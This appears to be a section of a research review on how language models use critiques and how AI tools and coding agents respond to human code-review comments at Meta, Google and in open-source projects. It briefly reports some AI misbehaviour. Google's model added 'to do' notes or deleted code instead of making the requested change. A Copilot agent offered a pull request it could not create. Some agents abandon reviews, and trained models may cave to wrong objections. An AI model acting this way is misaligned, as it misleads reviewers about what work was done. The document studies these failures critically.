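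### Reading the critique or solving the problem better

Training can improve a reviser's outputs by teaching it to use critiques better or by making it better at the task itself. The strongest evidence for better use of critiques comes from supervised revisers that had to make a particular edit. Tandon and colleagues' reviser was nearly useless without the right critique. The DeFacto summary editor also came much closer to the human edit when trained with the instruction than when trained without it.

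Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the right answer, whether or not the model followed the critique. A model can therefore do well by learning to try a different method after any failure. Song and colleagues partly tested this by replacing the critiques with a sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. The model trained this way did worse after two attempts than the one trained with full critiques, on both logic puzzles and mathematics, so the content of the critiques clearly helped. But the two models received different feedback in testing as well as in training, so the comparison does not show how much training improved the model's ability to use a critique.

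Another result from the Gemini experiments suggests that the model learned a general skill. The researchers trained a model to predict the teacher's critiques as well as respond to them, then had it criticise and revise its own answers without seeing the solution. It improved more than when it received hints from the teacher, who knew the answer. If the gain came mainly from information in the hints, the teacher's hints should have helped more. The model may instead have learned how to check this kind of work, which would also help it when no critic is available.

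Giving the trained model critiques written for other problems would help separate the two explanations. If training improves the use of critiques, the model's extra gain should shrink with these mismatched critiques. If the model has mainly become better at trying again, most of the gain should remain. None of the three reinforcement learning studies with critiques reports this test.

Their training also contains few reasons to doubt a critic. The model receives a critique only after it has failed, and the critic usually knows the answer or is much stronger, so the model never loses reward by changing its answer. A model trained this way could become more likely to give up a right answer when a user wrongly objects. The Gemini researchers raise this possibility but did not measure it. ReCrit's training, by contrast, includes criticism of right answers. A fuller training set would also include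 detailed critiques that are sometimes wrong, along with rewards for rejecting the wrong ones.

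## Human review comments in software companies

Most of the critiques discussed so far came from researchers, hired annotators or other models. Large software companies produce critiques in their ordinary work, because a colleague has to review each code change before it goes into use. The reviewer attaches comments to particular lines, and the author either edits the code or disputes the comment. Engineers at Google write millions of these comments a year, and an author spends about an hour of active work getting one change through review. Meta and Google have both trained models to write the edits that reviewers ask for.

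### Meta's system

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a reviewer's comment and proposes a patch, a small set of changes to the code. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model further on Meta's own code, then fine-tuned it on real comments paired with the patches engineers wrote in response. This is the supervised training described in the previous section, on a much larger scale.

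Raw pairs of comments and patches make poor training data because some comments don't ask for a change, and engineers often answer several comments with one patch. Annotators therefore kept only pairs in which the comment gave a clear instruction and the patch carried it out. Two experts reduced the first 5,000 pairs to 2,900, and a team of about seven contract workers spent 14 weeks bringing the total to 18,000. The researchers then trained a small model on some of these judgements and used it to select another 46,000 pairs in less than a day. The model was right only 79% of the time in a test, so the final set of 64,000 pairs must include some bad ones.

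To test the models offline, senior engineers chose 206 comments with good patches. A model got credit only if its patch produced exactly the same file as the engineer's, including variable names. Meta also used each model in production, where authors could apply its patches to their own code.

| Model | Same as the engineer's patch, offline | Applied, as a share of actionable comments | Applied, as a share of patches shown |
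|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Llama trained on 2,900 pairs | 63.1% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| Llama trained on 64,000 pairs | 68.0% | 19.7% | 28.7% |

On 206 comments, the best model led GPT-4o by 18 patches and the other Llama model by 10. Its larger training set may not explain all of the second difference, because it also accepted much longer inputs.

Some of the gain came from learning Meta's conventions. In one example, a reviewer suggested checking whether a dictionary contained a key and setting a value if it didn't. GPT-4o's patch did this correctly but used an outdated PHP function. The model trained on 2,900 pairs used the faster function that Meta's engineers prefer, and the model trained on 64,000 pairs did the same task with shorter code. All three patches followed the comment. GPT-4o therefore scored lower partly because it was unfamiliar with Meta's code,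 and only partly because it used critiques less well.

### From 68% to 20%

The best model matched the engineer's patch 68% of the time in the offline test, but in production engineers applied its patches to only 19.7% of actionable comments. The offline test leaves out several things that happen in production.

GPT-4o first classifies whether a comment is actionable, meaning that the reviewer is asking for a code change. The trained model then writes a patch. The system shows the patch if it builds and passes the automatic checks and tests, or if the reviewer approves it. The author then decides whether to use it.

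The comments are also harder than those in the benchmark, which all have clear instructions. When the researchers tested the classifier on 240 comments, about 19% of those it labeled actionable were not. These errors explain only a little of the gap, because the rate would still be 55% if the model wrote the right patch for 68% of the actionable comments and none of the others.

The two production rates imply that the system showed a patch for about 69% of the comments it considered actionable. More of the loss came afterwards, when authors left 71% of those patches unused. Many of the unused patches were presumably wrong, but an author might also have fixed the problem already or preferred a different solution. The count also misses some patches that authors pasted into their own editor and then reworked. The 19.7% therefore measures how often people used the patches, and the model probably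 did what the reviewer asked more often than that.

The offline test also did not predict the size of the improvement well. A nine-point lead over GPT-4o in the test became almost a doubling in production. Much of this came from more patches passing the checks, which raised the share of actionable comments displayed with a patch from about 50% with GPT-4o to 69%. Meta introduced the models one after another, so engineers' growing familiarity with the tool could also have contributed.

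### When reviewers saw the patches

Before introducing its own models, Meta ran a randomized trial in October and November 2024 that compared code reviews with and without patches from GPT-4o. With the patches, changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 5.5% or 6.7% more time looking at them (the paper gives both figures). Reviewers felt they had to check the model's patch as well as the author's code.

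Meta withdrew the feature and changed the display so that reviewers saw the patch only if they opened it. A second trial found no significant slowdown, and authors applied the patches about as often as before.

Neither trial showed that the patches made reviews finish sooner, which was the system's purpose. The time from submitting a change to closing its review was 3.0% longer in the first trial and 0.3% longer in the second, and both differences could be due to chance. Since authors used GPT-4o's patches for only about a tenth of actionable comments, any saving would have been small. The better Llama models might have saved more time, but Meta did not test them in a randomized trial.

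### Google's system

Google had already built a similar tool, which Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning*. The model receives the code with the reviewer's comment inserted at the relevant line, and writes an edit. In one example, the reviewer asked for a null check on a pointer before the program assigned a value through it, and the model wrapped the assignment in that check. The tool shows an edit only if the model gives it a high enough probability.

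The model produced an edit that met the confidence threshold for 49.0% of human reviewers' comments. Reviewers approved edits for 33.1% of all comments, and authors applied edits for 7.5%.

Meta's 19.7% and Google's 7.5% have different denominators, so they are not evidence that Meta's system works more than twice as well. Google divides by all human comments, including questions and discussion that may not call for an edit, while Meta divides only by those its classifier labels as actionable. If 38% of all comments at Meta were labeled actionable, its rate would also be 7.5% of all comments.

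For a closer comparison, Maddila and colleagues suggest dividing the number of Google's edits that were applied by the number its model was confident in. This gives about 15%, against Meta's 19.7%. The comparison is still inexact because Google selects comments by how confident the model is in its edit, while Meta selects them by whether the reviewer asks for an edit. The Meta researchers say they are not claiming to outperform Google's model.

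The companies also made opposite decisions about reviewers. Many of Google's reviewers were uncomfortable with a model interpreting their comments for the author, so Google began showing them the model's edit as they typed. They could reject it, and some reworded their comments until the model produced the edit they wanted. These reviewers adapted their critiques to the model, whereas most experiments keep the critique fixed.

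After this redesign, the share of comments that code authors resolved with the model's edits rose from 4.9% to 7.5%, though the new version also made the edits easier to see. Frömmgen and colleagues do not report whether the preview slowed reviewers down, which was the problem at Meta.

Google's early users found that the model sometimes responded to a comment without making the requested change. It added a "to do" note to make the change later, or deleted the block of code that the reviewer had commented on. The tool now hides both kinds of edit, even though deleting the code is occasionally right. It also hides edits more than five lines from the comment, a crude protection against over-editing. That filter reduced the share of previewed edits that users marked as bad from 8.5% to 6.7%.

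### Closed comments and fixed problems

An author who applies a patch has at least judged it worth using. Some weaker measures of success count a comment as resolved when someone closes the thread or changes the lines it refers to. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) shows how these measures can go wrong with a function called `parse_quantity`, which should reject zero and negative numbers. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the code then goes through four more versions.

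| Version | What changed | −3 | 0 | Problem fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | Accepted | Accepted | No |
| 1 | Someone reformats the code | Accepted | Accepted | No |
| 2 | A new check rejects negative numbers | Rejected | Accepted | No |
| 3 | The check moves to a helper function and also rejects zero | Rejected | Rejected | Yes |
| 4 | Someone changes the helper function | Rejected | Accepted | No |

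A tool that checks for changed lines would mark the comment as resolved at version 1, when the function still behaves as before. A tool that tests the reviewer's example, −3, would mark it as resolved at version 2 and miss the problem with zero. Only version 3 is right. The change that undoes the repair is in a different function, so a reviewer who rechecked the original lines might see nothing wrong.

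Alenezi constructed 441 histories of this kind from 12 types of defect and ran a full set of tests on every version. A simple proxy marked each comment as resolved once the commented lines had changed, and that label was permanent. It marked 460 of the 631 unfixed versions (72.9%) as resolved. Of the 171 it got right, 137 were easy because nobody had yet touched the code in question. The proxy also missed 41 repaired versions because the author had added code around the commented line without changing the line itself.

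The result shows how the proxy fails, but the 72.9% is not an estimate of how many closed comments in real projects hide an unfixed problem. The histories are synthetic, and 194 of the 631 unfixed versions contain only cosmetic edits like the one in version 1, which this proxy always gets wrong. Real projects may have far fewer such versions.

Running tests after every change worked much better, but the result depended on the tests. With only the reviewer's example as a test, this method accepted 37% of the unfixed versions, partly because the partial repairs were designed to pass that example. With three tests, it accepted 11%. Stopping after the first success with the same three tests raised the figure to 30% and missed every problem that came back.

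Even a full set of tests may not establish what the reviewer wanted. An AI agent that saw only the comments and the original code wrote a second set of tests, which gave different results from the first set on about 7% of versions of the code. Most of the differences came from comments that left something unspecified, such as whether an email domain may end in a dot.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which turns each human comment into a test, could also accept a partial repair. In one case, a reviewer pointed out that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash on the input `[1]`. The test tries only that input, so a repair that handled only `[1]` would pass. A test like this is still much better evidence than a closed thread.

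### Coding agents and human reviewers

In Meta's and Google's systems, a person writes the code and the model helps address reviewers' comments. Coding agents write the whole change and submit it as a pull request, a proposal to add code to a project. When a reviewer comments, the agent may have to respond. Most of the 2026 evidence on this comes from open-source projects, where anyone can read the exchange.

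*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) finds no recorded review comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests, so there are fewer exchanges to study than one might expect. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) covers only accepted pull requests in somewhat popular projects and finds comments on 1,501 of 6,819, or 22%. Developers accepted about 74% of agents' pull requests without modifying them. Cases where an agent has to revise are therefore a small and probably difficult minority.

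When people do comment, they most often want the code to do something different. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), 38.5% of about 19,000 comments concerned correctness, logic or features, 10.3% concerned style, and 10% asked to undo or abandon something. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions were guidance, such as explaining a project's context or enforcing its conventions. GPT-4o lacked this kind of project knowledge at Meta.

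Zhong and colleagues compared 6,519 conversations in which people reviewed agents' code with 116,874 in which they reviewed other people's. Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer, and 17.5% of them led to a related code change without further discussion, compared with 47.6% of those about human-written code.

That comparison makes agents look worse than the evidence supports. When a human author replies to a human reviewer, the study counts the reply as part of the same round, but a reply from an agent starts a new one. About two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued with a reply from the agent, so they could not count towards the 17.5%. Of the third that ended without one, about half led to a code change, much as with human-written code. The difference is therefore mostly due to how often agents reply, and is little evidence of how well they revise.

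An agent's reply can still waste a reviewer's time. In one project, a reviewer asked GitHub's Copilot agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to undo those changes and create the new pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent answered that it could not create pull requests. The reviewer complained that it should have said so before making the offer, in a conversation that went on for 16 turns. The agent had acknowledged the comment without carrying it out, as Google's model did with its "to do" notes.

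Agents can also fail to respond at all. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, call this ghosting. They counted a pull request as abandoned if a person commented on it, no new code followed for more than 14 days, and the project rejected it. In a sample of 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, the rate was 3.8%, ranging from 0.9% for Devin to 10.0% for OpenAI's Codex. (The paper is unclear about whether these are shares of all such pull requests or only of the rejected ones.)

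Dao and colleagues conclude that agents frequently fail when a change needs several rounds of revision. Their rates are too low to support "frequently", but they cover only ghosting, the most extreme failure, in which the agent stops responding. An agent that submits new code without addressing the comment would not count as ghosting. The rates could also overstate agents' failures, because some of the silence may be the fault of a person who never asked the agent to continue. Rejected pull requests often give agents little to respond to. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of rejected pull requests had no clear feedback from a reviewer.

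Acceptance of a pull request doesn't prove that its code is right. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later changes that repaired a problem in an accepted pull request. Such a repair was needed within 30 days for 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of people's from the same period. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. The agent that submitted the original code also submitted the repair in 69.6% of cases, although a person may have noticed the problem and asked for the repair.

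These studies use pull requests from 2025, and newer agents are much more capable. None of the studies directly measures how often an agent's revision does what the reviewer asked, and reviewers care about more than that. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that most did not object to AI-written code as such. They wanted a contributor who would respond to comments, explain the change and take responsibility for the code after the project accepted it.
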